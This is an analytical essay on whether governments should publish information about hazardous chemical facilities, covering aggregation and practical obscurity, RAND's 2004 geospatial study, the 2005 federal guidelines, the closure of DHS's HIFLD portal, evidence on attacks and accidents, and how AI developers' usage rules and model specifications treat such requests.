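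CVI protects the security file but not the information a company must report under other laws, so a plant could not make its Tier II report confidential by sending the same figures to Homeland Security. FERC makes a similar distinction between the location of a power line and the engineering study of it. A neighbour has a reason to know that a warehouse holds ammonium nitrate, but hardly ever needs to know about weaknesses in its security, such as a broken camera.

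Congress let the program's authority expire on July 28, 2023, when the program covered roughly 3,200 high-risk sites. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran it, could no longer inspect the sites' security or require companies to report their chemicals and check employees against the terrorist watch list. It could still advise companies that wanted help, and it kept protecting the CVI it already held. The inventories under the 1986 Act and the risk management plans continued as before.

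After the lapse, the public still could not read the security plans, and the program's federal inspectors no longer checked whether facilities followed them. That strengthens the argument for caution with lists of sites, because some of those sites may now be easier to attack. It also gives neighbours a reason to ask more questions, since they can no longer assume that the federal government is asking them.

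### What the neighbours needed

| Stockpile | What neighbours needed | What they could do without |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions depot | Whether a blast could reach them, how they would be warned, where to go | Which building held what, and the detailed blast maps |
| Chemical weapons depots | The type of agent, how far and how fast it could spread, when to leave and when to stay inside | Exact tonnage, the position of each bunker, guard arrangements |
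| Fertilizer dealer | That the site held ammonium nitrate, roughly how much, that it could explode, how far back to stay | The site's security weaknesses, and a list of every similar site in the state |

The firefighters needed more detail than the residents did, including where in the building the fertilizer was. Researchers and reporters may also have good reasons to want the statewide list, since it can show how many other towns have a school near stored fertilizer. After the explosion, the CSB counted 19 other Texas sites with more than 10,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home. Readers didn't need the addresses to see from this count that other towns faced a similar risk.

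The fact that mattered most in West, Texas, was that ammonium nitrate can explode in a fire. It was in any chemistry reference and wasn't specific to any one plant. An AI model could explain it to anyone who typed in the chemical's name from a Tier II report.

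## Can facts that are harmless apart be dangerous together?

Glen Milner combined scattered public records to learn about the Navy's munitions depot, and an attacker could do the same. Officials who worry about this often have two different problems in mind, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

Aggregation means combining separate public facts into a collection that reveals more than each fact does alone. Suppose a state holds 500 reports, each giving the amount of gas at one plant. Someone would have to compare all 500 to learn which plant has the most gas.

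Practical obscurity is the protection a public fact has because finding it takes time, travel or skill. It can protect a single fact. If the only copy of a plant's report sits in a county office that opens only on weekday mornings, few people from elsewhere will read it, even though anyone is allowed to.

Aggregation concerns what facts reveal together, which is separate from their obscurity, or how hard they are to collect. A drawing in a county archive can be obscure and still reveal everything by itself. Even if all 500 reports were a click away, the ranking would not exist until somebody made it. An agency worried about the ranking has to leave something out of the reports or stop people from assembling them. If it relies on obscurity instead, it can lose that protection without publishing anything new, because a scanner, a search engine or an AI model can make the search easy.

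### The FBI's rap sheets

The legal idea of practical obscurity comes from a case about criminal records. The FBI compiles "rap sheets", which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms, from information that police forces around the country supply. A CBS News reporter and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the rap sheets of several brothers. The FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but withheld the file of the one still living.

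In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FBI in a dispute over a rap sheet. Many of the entries on a rap sheet were already public in courthouse files and police records, but the Court saw a great difference between records that someone might find by searching offices across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press later explained that the information was available elsewhere but still "practically obscure". Schulz's encyclopedia entry, *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, credits the decision with bringing that concept into FOIA law. The U.S. Department of Justice, which won the case, called the victory "strikingly broad" in *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989).

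The Court's ruling did not extend to chemical plants, because it applied an exemption that protects personal privacy, and information about a chlorine tank is not personal. That is one reason Congress had to write a separate exemption for offsite consequence analyses ten years later. But the principle that the law can treat a compilation differently from the public facts in it does carry over.

### Three thousand hours

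Obscurity can give considerable protection, because searching records one by one takes a long time. About 12,000 facilities file risk management plans. If a person needs 15 minutes (an invented figure) to find and read each facility's record, reading all of them takes 3,000 hours, or 75 weeks of full-time work. If somebody has put the same records in a sortable database, one query finds the largest chemical stock in seconds.

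Comparing all the plants takes 3,000 hours. A reporter who wants to count the plants near schools has to spend that time, and so does a researcher who wants to know whether small plants have more accidents. An attacker may need only one site, and it doesn't have to be the worst in the country. Reading 20 records takes five hours, and if they are chosen at random, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of the plants is in the top tenth by size. Somebody who picks a plant because it is nearby, or because they used to work there, doesn't need a list.

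Scattering the records can therefore take up 75 weeks of a reporter's time but only an afternoon of an attacker's. The database could still be dangerous, because if a handful of plants could do far more damage than the rest of the top tenth, a complete ranking would identify them and a small sample probably would not. How much a ranking helps attackers depends on how widely the plants differ in the damage they could do and on whether attackers look for the worst one.

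### An argument with no natural limit

The mosaic effect that worried officials in 2000 is also known as the mosaic theory. Judge Williams recounted in a 2019 appeals court opinion that FBI director William Webster published an article in 1982 about "Operation Mosaic", a test the bureau had run on seemingly innocuous information released under FOIA. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the basic idea uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but points out that people usually offer it as an argument.

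David Pozen, then a law student, examined that argument in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Yale Law Journal, 2005). He found that agencies had begun to use the theory more aggressively after the September 11 attacks. In the abstract, he calls the theory "essentially valid" but criticizes agencies for applying it in ways that nobody could disprove and that invited abuse.

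In a 2005 radio interview with WNYC Studios, Pozen explained that any fact might become dangerous when combined with another, so the reasoning has a "limitless character" and could justify withholding almost anything. A requester cannot rebut it, because the agency does not have to name the adversary, the other facts or how they would be used. Pozen suspected that agencies would use the theory when their other reasons were weak.

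Pozen's worst example was a case in which the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings to the public after the attacks. The court accepted the mosaic argument for all of them without asking what any particular hearing might reveal, and remarked that it could not see the mosaic itself. Pozen knew of only one FOIA case in which the argument had failed. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on how often the FBI used a power to search without immediately notifying the target. The government argued that adversaries could adapt if they knew the pattern. The judge examined that claim, found it too weak and ordered the release.

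The interviewer objected to Pozen that intelligence agencies know better than judges which pieces fit together. Pozen agreed that courts should defer to the agencies, but said they should not give up their review. That seems right, and it suggests that anyone who makes a mosaic argument should at least name the pieces, say what they reveal together and explain how that would help somebody do harm. The Justice Department came close to this in 2000, when it explained that distances and populations would let people compare plants. EPA did not come close in 2026, when it proposed to drop the map from its online tool.

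### What RAND found in 629 datasets

After the September 11 attacks, federal agencies hurriedly took maps and databases offline with little guidance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and analyses satellite images for the government, asked RAND, a research organisation, to work out which public data an attacker could actually use. RAND published the results in 2004 as *Mapping the Risks*.

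The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs, offices and initiatives that published geospatial data, or data tied to a location. From these they picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details about important sites. Because they selected for sensitivity, the proportion of sensitive data across the whole government was probably lower than in their sample.

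They then tested the datasets for usefulness and uniqueness. To judge usefulness, RAND's targeting specialists rated how much each dataset would help an attacker choose a site or plan an attack. To judge uniqueness, the team looked for the same information in more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including company websites, universities, county maps, campaign groups and a scuba diver's page about conditions around an oil platform.

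| Result | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant at first glance, before RAND considered what attackers need | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker, but not essential | 36 | 5.7% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |
| Potentially useful and also hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |

RAND narrowed the 493 to 36 by asking what an attacker would do with the data. Many of the 493 gave only a site's general location, which is also in a phone book or on a road map. RAND reasoned that attackers have a wide choice of targets and methods, can usually visit a site, and will settle for a plan that is good enough. Information for choosing a target is therefore abundant. Current details of a site's interior and security are much scarcer, and RAND advised agencies to look more closely at any public source of them. It made a similar exception for data that expose a network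 weakness not obvious from outside.

Agencies had already withdrawn the four datasets in the last row or put them behind passwords. They had also withdrawn 35 others since the attacks, none of which RAND rated as highly. By RAND's ratings, about nine in ten of the withdrawals it identified had removed data of little special value to an attacker. The ratings were rough judgements by RAND's own analysts, who could not open two of the four most significant datasets because of the passwords.

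RAND gave 70 datasets at least a low rating for significance, and about 40 percent of these were tools for analysing or comparing sites, not plain collections of data. A housing department website, for instance, let people view toxic chemical facilities and the surrounding population together. RAND rated the website as insignificant because its information was too general and easy to find elsewhere. It thought that a more detailed tool of this kind could help somebody choose a target more carefully, but saw no compelling evidence that attackers try to find the best target.

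RAND's numbers are good evidence that most federal datasets were harmless on their own, but weaker evidence about combinations, because the researchers excluded any new information that someone might create by merging data from different sources. They accepted that merging might help an attacker, but wanted agencies to identify the pieces by how an attacker would use them.

### The 2005 guidelines

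RAND's tests went into official guidance the next year. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) set out a procedure for any organisation that produces such data and worries about publishing it. The committee coordinates mapping across federal agencies. Its procedure has 14 steps, which come down to these:

1. Did your organisation produce the data? If not, follow the producer's instructions. If there are none, presume that no restrictions apply.
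2. Would the data help somebody choose a target or plan an attack? If not, do not restrict them.
3. Is the sensitive information hard to observe and unavailable from open sources? If not, do not restrict it.
4. Do the security costs of publishing outweigh the benefits to society? If not, do not restrict the data.
5. Could you remove or blur the sensitive part and still serve the public? If so, and if you have the authority, publish the changed version after putting it through the same questions.
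6. Otherwise, restrict who may see, use or pass on the data, if the law lets you. If it doesn't, you may not.

An organisation may restrict information only if it answers yes at steps 2, 3 and 4, and the committee tells it to use the minimum safeguards necessary. The committee does not count the existence of a facility or its general layout as sensitive. It warns that security advisers may overestimate the risk and are unlikely to know how much information is available elsewhere. It also forbids organisations to plant false information in their data.

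The procedure is less help with the hardest cases. In one of its examples, a facility stores 50,000 pounds of a hazardous chemical and another stores 20. Publishing the quantities could guide an attacker to the larger stock, but the quantity is also what a neighbour most wants to know. The committee asks, but doesn't answer, whether it would be enough to tell people that the chemical is there without saying how much. It would not be enough for the resident of the imaginary town, who has reason to ask about evacuation if the facility stores 50,000 pounds but no reason to act if it stores 20.

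The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025), a guide for airports, still draws on the guidelines. It reproduces the committee's decision tree and suggests that airports adopt something similar.

Yet testing one dataset at a time can miss aggregation. Suppose ten agencies each hold a dataset that is also available elsewhere. At step 3, each agency correctly concludes that it has no reason to restrict its own. Someone then merges all ten into a table that exists nowhere else. The committee lists such "derived" data among the matters the guidelines do not address, but it advises whoever makes a derived dataset to put it through the procedure and to consult the producers of any sensitive data used in it.

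That advice puts the responsibility on whoever combines the facts. Someone who ranks a state's plants by the amount of gas they hold cannot stop at step 1 by pointing out that the figures came from somebody else, because the ranking is new. Step 2 is easy, since a ranking would help somebody choose among them. The argument would be about step 3, where the committee asks whether information is "readily" available. It isn't clear whether a ranking counts as readily available if anyone could make it in 3,000 hours but nobody has.

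### The map portal that closed

In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) withdrew a large collection of this kind. Its Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data (HIFLD) program gathered maps from dozens of federal agencies. DHS's *Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data* page offered more than 400 datasets on schools, hospitals, power plants, highways, ports and much else, which anyone could download through a portal called HIFLD Open. A separate tier, HIFLD Secure, held licensed data and data for official use only. Access required government credentials or an account on a DHS information network, approval and a signed data use agreement.

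The open portal was valuable because it brought separate datasets together. Project Geospatial's *The Phoenix Project* describes how an emergency manager could see a nursing home, the power lines that served it, the evacuation routes and the flood zones on one map, and decide before a hurricane whom to move. New Orleans used the data for emergency response and large public events, according to its mapping manager, who spoke after the closure at a webinar held by the NAPSG Foundation, which supports mapping by public safety agencies.

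DHS discontinued HIFLD Open on August 26, 2025, according to Project Geospatial's *The Rise, Power, and Uncertain Future of America's Open Infrastructure Data*. The secure tier remained, and the title of a webinar included a call for "secure use cases", meaning examples of work that needs the restricted data.

The information remained largely available after the portal went offline. Archivists saved a final snapshot just before the closure. Their announcement, *Federal GIS Data Saved and Archived*, explains that much of the content is still available from the agencies that produced it and will keep updating it, but that it will be harder to gather. Public Environmental Data Partners' *HIFLD Next* then announced a volunteer portal with more than 400 layers to browse and download, including an archive of the old collection. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level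 Data* page offers a search of more than a million data points.

The closure therefore did little for security. It made the data harder to find only for people who didn't know about the copies, and it could not undo the aggregation, because anyone could already have downloaded the whole collection. RAND had warned in 2004 that withdrawing published data might be futile for this reason.

The closure did end official updates to the collection, which probably hurts emergency managers more than attackers. Power plants and ports don't move, so an old snapshot will identify most of them for years, but a manager deciding where to send ambulances has to know which hospitals are open this month. In *Beyond Preservation*, Public Environmental Data Partners regret losing a shared, authoritative reference more than losing the files. Some officials can still get current data through HIFLD Secure, but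 reporters and most private planners presumably cannot.

DHS might have gained more security by keeping the portal and removing the few layers that failed the 2005 tests. Closing it would have made more sense if the collection had been new, or if its contents had changed fast enough to make old copies useless.

### Do language models change the calculation?

Bridget Bean and Trevar Kolodny think AI makes such collections more dangerous. Both worked at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Bean led as acting director in early 2025, and are now visiting fellows at the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research organisation. In May 2026 they sent EPA a comment, in their own names, on its proposal to restore a limited version of its online tool for risk management plans.

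They argue that scattered disclosure gave protection. Under the 2024 rule, an attacker would have had to collect facts from thousands of companies, and they call this friction "a meaningful, if imperfect, security feature". EPA's database would remove that friction. They add that the Justice Department warned about such databases in 2000, before large language models and automated data collection, which "dramatically lower the technical barrier" to extracting useful intelligence from public data.

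Their description of the database doesn't match what EPA has proposed.

| What Bean and Kolodny expect one query to return | What EPA's proposal lists |
|---|---|
| Facility locations | A search by county or facility name, and no map |
| Inventories of regulated substances | Names and safety data sheets, but no quantities |
| Offsite consequence analyses | Not included |
| Accident histories | Included |
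| Results for thousands of facilities at once | Results for a county or a named facility |

The differences matter because the missing items would let somebody rank plants by the harm they could do. Bean and Kolodny also warn that the database would combine chemical quantities with population figures, but the proposal lists neither. Access after the 2024 rule was also easier than they suggest, because EPA's earlier national tool was online for 13 months.

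Their recommendation is closer to EPA's than the tone of their comment suggests. They would let EPA publish the names of the regulated substances and local authorities' contact details, but not the safety data sheets, accident histories or exercise schedules. Their case for withholding the data sheets is weak under the 2005 test of uniqueness, since anybody who knows a chemical's name can easily find one. They have a better case on accident histories, which are specific to a plant and might show where it is vulnerable, but a neighbour also has a reason to read about that particular plant.

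Bean and Kolodny are right that federal control of a database offers no security once anyone can search it anonymously. They are also right that AI matters here, though it probably matters least for a tidy database, which people could sort in seconds long before language models existed. A model saves far more work when the facts are spread across thousands of documents with different layouts, some of them scanned, and this weakens the friction that Bean and Kolodny want to preserve. If a model could cut the reading time from 15 minutes a record to a few seconds, the 3,000 hours would shrink to less than a day, and keeping the records apart would no longer protect much. A limited search, such as EPA's, also protects mainly by requiring effort, so it too becomes weaker as software does more of the work.

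This can support opposite policies. Under the 2005 guidelines, an organisation has less reason to restrict a fact as it becomes easier to find elsewhere, because restricting it achieves less. Better search tools would therefore lead to fewer restrictions. Bean and Kolodny conclude instead that the government should publish less in the first place. Their approach makes sense for facts that are not yet public, such as the results of a new engineering study. The guidelines' approach is better for a chemical name that a company has already put on its website and in a county file.

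## Do attackers use public information, and does disclosure make people safer?

Publishing less protects people only if attackers rely on public records. For disclosure to make people safer, residents, companies or fire crews have to act on what they read. Researchers have looked for evidence of both, but have much better data on accidents than on attacks.

### Three hundred attacks

*Analysis of physical and cyber security-related events* (Casson Moreno, Reniers and colleagues, 2018) covers 300 events from 1970 to 2017 in which somebody deliberately interfered with the normal running of a site, pipeline or vehicle that held a significant amount of hazardous material. The attacker didn't have to want a disaster, so the count includes fuel thefts and computer intrusions.

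The team searched nine databases of accidents, terrorism and cyber incidents for words such as "sabotage" and "theft", in English and in each database's own language. It then searched newspapers and scientific papers, which added only 4 percent of the events. The largest source was the Global Terrorism Database, which American researchers maintain and which supplied 109 events.

Europe had 44 percent of the events, the Americas 26 percent, Asia 20 percent and Africa 10 percent. These shares partly reflect who keeps records. All nine databases are European or American, and the researchers attribute part of the regional pattern to differences in reporting rules. They also link the rise in recorded events after 1998 to a European directive that required companies to report major accidents. That directive covers attacks poorly. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, notes in a bulletin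 on past accidents that intentional acts do not in principle count as major accidents under it.

The recorded attacks killed 913 people, but fewer than one attack in ten killed anyone. Attacks on pipelines caused 85 percent of the deaths. That leaves about 137 deaths in 47 years at all other sites, or roughly three a year worldwide. Accidents at American plants with risk management plans killed more than twice that many people a year in the late 1990s.

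An average like this can be misleading. In 2006, two attempts to steal fuel from pipelines in Nigeria together killed more than 500 people, which is more than half of all the deaths in the 300 events. Someone adding up the deaths in 2005 would have found less than half the present total and might have concluded that such events were never very deadly. The death toll from attacks on chemical plants could be just as unreliable a guide to the future, because one very bad event would greatly increase it.

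### Nothing in North America since the 1970s

Iaiani, Casson Moreno and colleagues (2021) followed up the earlier work in *Analysis of events involving the intentional release of hazardous substances*, looking for links between types of attacker, industries and outcomes. They found that theft was closely associated with oil and gas pipelines, and vandalism with the transport of hazardous substances. EPA, which has used the study in its rulemakings, says the researchers documented 84 incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. It also says their database contains no terrorist event after the 1970s in the North American process industries, excluding transport and pipelines.

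That finding is reassuring about terrorism, but it doesn't cover other intentional attacks. In their 2018 study, Casson Moreno and colleagues found that the main threats in the United States were cyber-attacks and vandalism, which are not necessarily terrorism. Yet in its 2026 summary of the 2024 rule, EPA said the evidence showed that no industry now in the program had suffered any intentional event since the 1970s. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 study. It is safer to say only that the researchers found no terrorist attack on a fixed plant.

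The databases the team searched also limit what we can conclude from the zero. The only American accident database among the nine covers pipelines and the transport of hazardous materials, so the team could easily have missed an arson or sabotage at an American chemical plant unless it was terrorism, a cyber incident or big news. The zero for terrorism is more trustworthy because the Global Terrorism Database covers the whole world from 1970 to 2015.

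Security officials also reply that a count of attacks leaves out the ones that police stopped. For example, the two domestic plots that the Justice Department cited in 2000 both came well after the last event in EPA's reading. Other plots may remain classified, and some people may have given up before anyone noticed them. The public cannot tell how many such cases there are. Officials who know of more could at least publish a number, and until they do, outsiders have no reason to assume it is large.

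### What did the attackers know?

Even a perfect list of attacks would not show whether disclosure had helped the attackers. For each event, Casson Moreno and colleagues recorded details such as the place, industry, substances, casualties, type of attacker and what happened. They did not set out to record how attackers chose their targets or what they had read beforehand. For about 10 percent of the events, they could not determine the type of attacker.

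EPA nevertheless describes the two studies as showing that the availability of information did not contribute to intentional criminal acts. The 2018 study can't support that conclusion because it did not examine the question. It supports the weaker claim that attacks on chemical plants in North America have been rare, so public data can have contributed to only a few so far.

The researchers' findings suggest that many attackers did not need public records. Iaiani and colleagues found that insiders with permission to enter were responsible for several successful attacks. An employee or contractor already knows what a plant holds, probably in more detail than EPA would publish. A thief who taps a pipeline needs to know where it is, but doesn't need an estimate of how many neighbours a leak would reach. The American plotters whom the Justice Department cited in 2000 also had personal knowledge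 of their targets, according to commenters at the time.

Some attackers do use public sources. In the American Gas Association's example, a climate activist used federal maps. Whether the maps made a difference depends on what the activist would have done without them. The activist could probably have found a place to act anyway by using the markers at road crossings, perhaps with more driving.

A court record may show that a defendant looked at a public map, but it will rarely show that the defendant depended on it. Three questions would help to tell the two apart:

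- Did the person choose the target before or after reading the public source?
- Was the decisive fact also visible from the road, or known to anyone who worked there?
- Did the source help the person compare many sites, or only confirm details of one?

The last question matters most for the disputes over chemical plants, because in 2000 the Justice Department mainly feared that an attacker would compare thousands of them. Neither an insider attack nor a search for a convenient stretch of pipe is an example of this. The activist's case is closer, but a map of routes does not rank sites by how many people an attack would kill.

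### Fewer accidents, without the website

Accidents are much easier to count. EPA recorded 147 in 2014, when the program covered 12,396 facilities, and 81 in 2023, when it covered 11,510. The rate fell by about 41 percent, from 11.9 accidents per thousand facilities to 7.0.

Openness probably didn't cause this decline in accidents. Accidents fell before EPA opened its online tool, when most residents had to visit a reading room or file a request to learn much about a plant. Companies can evidently become safer without a public website, though accidents might have fallen faster with one.

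A different set of figures better supports disclosure. Of 801 facilities that had a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, 279, or 35 percent, had another within ten years. By comparison, only 757 of the roughly 12,000 facilities in the program, or about 6 percent, had at least one accident between 2014 and 2023. EPA cites the 522 facilities that did not have another accident to argue that one accident is a poor reason to require an outside audit.

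A plant that has had an accident is therefore more than five times as likely to have one in the next decade as a typical plant. Part of the reason is surely that large, complicated plants have more things that can go wrong, but the fact is useful to neighbours whatever the reason. They can find out whether a plant has had an accident from its accident history, which doesn't include the size of the vulnerable zone or the number of people inside it.

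Disclosure under this program can still reach only some of the danger. Chernila and Pacenza cite a tracker run by the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, which counted 213 dangerous chemical incidents in 2025. Only 66 of them, or 31 percent, were at facilities with risk management plans. By early May 2026 the coalition had counted another 105, with 26 at such facilities. Of the 105, 31 caused injuries, 24 led to an evacuation and seven caused deaths. (The coalition and EPA count different things, so the 66 incidents in 2025 do not continue the decline from 81 in 2023.)

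So more than two-thirds of the incidents happened in places where neighbours would have learned nothing from even a perfect version of EPA's tool. The fertilizer that exploded in West, Texas, was missing from the dealer's plan for a similar reason.

Chernila and Pacenza also point to an explosion at a Texas refinery in March 2026, while the tool was offline. They argue that access to the plan would have been instrumental, but do not say what a resident or firefighter would have done differently with it. Emergency services can get plans through official channels, and a resident who first opens one after hearing an explosion has very little time to read. A plan seems more likely to help people who studied it months earlier.

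### Did publicity reduce pollution?

The most familiar evidence that disclosure changes how companies behave comes from the Toxics Release Inventory. In 2000 EPA relied on a 43 percent fall in reported emissions since 1988. At least two things besides companies' embarrassment over the published figures could have produced part of that decline.

Ordinary regulation could explain some of the drop in reported emissions. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, two years after EPA's 1988 baseline, and a company that installed a filter to comply with a new limit would have reported lower emissions even if nobody had published its figures. Disclosure may also have encouraged Congress and the states to pass stricter rules, in which case it deserves some credit for their results. Comparing emissions before and after 1988 can't separate the effects of disclosure from those of regulation.

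Reported releases can also fall because a company has changed its method, since the law lets companies estimate their releases instead of measuring them. The reporting thresholds can exaggerate a reduction too. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent a year and 500 pounds of it escape. If the factory cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it falls below the 10,000-pound threshold and no longer has to file a form. Its reported releases drop by 500 pounds, but if the same fraction escapes as before, its actual releases drop by only about 29 pounds.

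Researchers could better estimate the effect of publicity by comparing plants that face the same pollution limits but different disclosure duties, and by checking the plants' reports against air measurements. EPA took a step in that direction in 2000 when it compared companies with and without bad press, but reporters may have picked companies that were about to improve anyway, for instance because regulators were already pursuing them.

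House prices are a less direct measure. In 2017 EPA cited two studies in which disclosure made prices near facilities better reflect the hazard. That helps buyers avoid overpaying for a house beside a dangerous tank, but it hurts owners who have to sell. If a buyer goes elsewhere and someone with less money moves in, just as many people live beside the tank.

All of this evidence concerns routine pollution or the housing market. A company can cut the solvent that escapes from its stack every day and do nothing about a valve that might fail once in 30 years. The inventory is reasonable evidence that managers respond to public numbers. But to conclude that publishing accident data would prevent accidents, one has to assume that managers would respond to a rare and uncertain danger as they do to an annual total in the newspaper. EPA's case of the wastewater plant that replaced its chlorine early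 shows that managers can respond this way, but not how often they do.

### Does it help people prepare?

Disclosure could also protect people by teaching them what to do in an accident, even if it prevented none. EPA cites two research reviews on this. In 2020, Carter, Drury and Amlôt reviewed studies of how the public engages with advance information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. EPA concludes from their review that people who know a facility's location and the possible disasters are better prepared. According to EPA, a 2025 update by Boyce and colleagues found that any education before an incident improved people's knowledge and their intention to act, and that more intensive training led to greater engagement and response.

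This is probably the best evidence that telling people about hazards protects them, because it concerns emergencies rather than annual emissions. But it supports a database less strongly than it appears to, for two reasons.

People who know what to do in a release, and intend to do it, may still end up in danger. Someone may say in a survey that they would stay inside and close the windows, but in a real release drive towards the plant to collect a child from school. Researchers can rarely test whether training keeps people safe in a real release, because one would have to happen in a town where people had recently been trained.

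The reviews are also about education, while the argument over EPA's tool is mostly about raw data. A leaflet or a school drill can teach people how to seal a room, but a page that lists a chemical's name and a plant's past accidents can't. Few people think leaflets or drills would help an attacker. If most of the benefit comes from training, a town could get much of it without publishing anything that worries security officials.

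Local officials still need the data to design the training, because whether people should leave or stay indoors depends on the chemical and how far it could travel. Residents may also take a drill more seriously if they know that a nearby plant has had an accident. Both are plausible reasons to publish some facts about particular plants, but neither requires a list of every plant.

### Comparing frequent and rare harms

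The harm of disclosure is hard to subtract from its benefit because the two are measured with different kinds of evidence. EPA can count accidents every year. In a doctoral thesis on security at industrial sites, Iaiani separates the chance that somebody attempts an attack, the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Engineers can estimate the last two from the design of a plant. The first depends on people's motives and on politics, and Iaiani leaves it largely to intelligence analysts, sociologists and political analysts.

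Public information might prompt an attack that would not otherwise have happened, or reveal a weakness that makes an attack more likely to succeed. It might also steer an attacker towards a site with more neighbours without changing the number of attacks. A count of attacks would then show no effect, even if the attack harmed many more people.

An invented example shows how much depends on the first number. Suppose that putting a dataset online would prevent five accidents a year, about 6 percent of the current total, and that a successful attack would do as much harm as 2,000 average accidents. The last three columns of this table show the expected extra harm from attacks each year, measured in average accidents, if the data made an attack more likely. Disclosure is worthwhile wherever the figure is below five.

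| Yearly chance of an attack without the data | Chance of 40 years with no attack | Data raise the chance by 10% | Data raise it by 50% | Data double it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 20 | 13% | 10 | 50 | 100 |

Someone who believes the top row would publish even if the data doubled the danger. Someone who believes the bottom row would refuse even if the data raised it by a tenth. They could agree completely about accidents, about how bad an attack would be and about how much the data would help, and still reach opposite conclusions. (If the data caused no extra attacks but led an attacker to a site where the harm would be twice as great, the last column would apply.)

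The historical record does little to show which row is right. North American plants have gone forty years without a terrorist attack, which makes 1 in 20 look too high, though not impossible. The record hardly helps in choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, because a long quiet period is likely under both. With the middle row, publishing is right if the data raise the chance of an attack by 10 percent and wrong if they raise it by 50 percent, and nobody can measure that difference.

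The harm an attack would do is nearly as uncertain. Chernila and Pacenza quote the Justice Department's finding in 2000 that in almost half of the worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals, or more than 7,000 of them, a release could reach over 1,000 people, though it would not harm all of them. If an attack did as much harm as 200 average accidents instead of 2,000, every figure in the last three columns would be a tenth as large, and disclosure would do more harm than good only in the case where it doubled a 1 in 20 chance of an attack.

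The benefit is uncertain too, although a government could in principle measure it. EPA could put its tool online for a random half of the country's counties and keep it offline for the rest. If each half started with about 40 accidents a year, distinguishing the tool's effect from chance would take about three years if it prevented a quarter of accidents, and about 19 years if it prevented a tenth.

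In 2019, EPA concluded from accident rates that programs like New Jersey's, which set requirements for safer technology, did not reduce accidents. In 2022, it decided that the relevant industries in New Jersey had too few accidents, between none and two a year, to support any meaningful conclusion. The effect of a website will be even harder to measure, because a website doesn't change how plants operate as directly as a state program does.

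### What "no new data" can support

In February 2026 the EPA acknowledged that it knew of no new data linking public access to certain sensitive facility information with more crime or intentional releases, which weakens its case for removing the map.

EPA's statement does not establish that disclosure is safe. How much a lack of evidence matters depends on how long the information was available and whether anyone would have noticed its misuse. EPA does not describe a systematic search of criminal cases, so its statement may mean only that nobody has sent it such data.

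Some kinds of information have been public for much longer than others. The Toxics Release Inventory has been a national, searchable public database for decades, and EPA says it has not increased security risks. If attackers found lists of chemicals and addresses very useful, somebody would probably have come across a case by now. That is a fairly good reason to keep publishing such information, including the names of the chemicals at a plant.

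EPA's online tool was open too briefly to show anything, and both incident studies appeared before it opened, so the quiet decades in them say nothing about it either way. (They also came too early to include attackers with access to today's AI models.)

The government has never put its database of offsite consequence analyses online. Opponents of this restriction can cite the lack of recorded attacks as evidence that there was never a threat, while supporters can cite it as evidence that the restriction worked. Waiting longer won't settle the disagreement while the database stays offline. The same is true of the national ranking that Congress forbade officials to publish.

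## What do AI developers' rules say about such requests?

AI companies also have to decide without that evidence. Their published rules mostly concern help with attacks, dangerous instructions and private facts about people. A table of chemical plants compiled from public records doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes two sets of rules. Its usage policies govern what customers may do with its products, and its Model Spec covers how its models should respond. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a formal framework for model behavior. A user who asks an ordinary-looking question while hiding a plan to attack a plant breaks the usage policies, but a model that answers the question may have fully followed the Spec.

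### Bans on helping with attacks

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers from using its services for terrorism or violence, for developing, obtaining or using weapons, or for destroying or breaching other people's systems or property. This plainly rules out using them to choose a chemical plant to attack, even with public information. But the bans depend on the user's purpose, which OpenAI usually can't see, since a resident and an attacker can type the same question.

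OpenAI mentions critical infrastructure only in a rule about automation, which forbids customers from letting AI take high-stakes actions there without human review. The rule would apply to an AI system that opens valves at a waterworks, but not to one that describes the waterworks to a neighbour. The policies don't mention public facts about facilities, or lists or rankings of sites.

The developers' rules mention aggregation, but only of facts about people. They bar customers from aggregating, monitoring, profiling or distributing individuals' private or sensitive information without authorisation. The Supreme Court likewise relied on privacy when it let the FBI withhold a rap sheet in 1989.

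OpenAI also requires users to get its approval before using its services for law enforcement or national security, which could affect some legitimate users. A fire chief planning an evacuation presumably doesn't need approval, but a police officer on the same local emergency planning committee might need it to ask which plants to patrol.

### "Strategic insights"

In the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to give "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts but leave out step-by-step instructions, "calculations, or strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm".

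Some questions about the imaginary factory are easy to answer under this rule. The name of the gas in its tank is a neutral fact. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether a US program for dangerous pathogens regulates the Ebola virus, and the model should simply say yes and give the category. Asking whether EPA lists the factory's gas is much the same.

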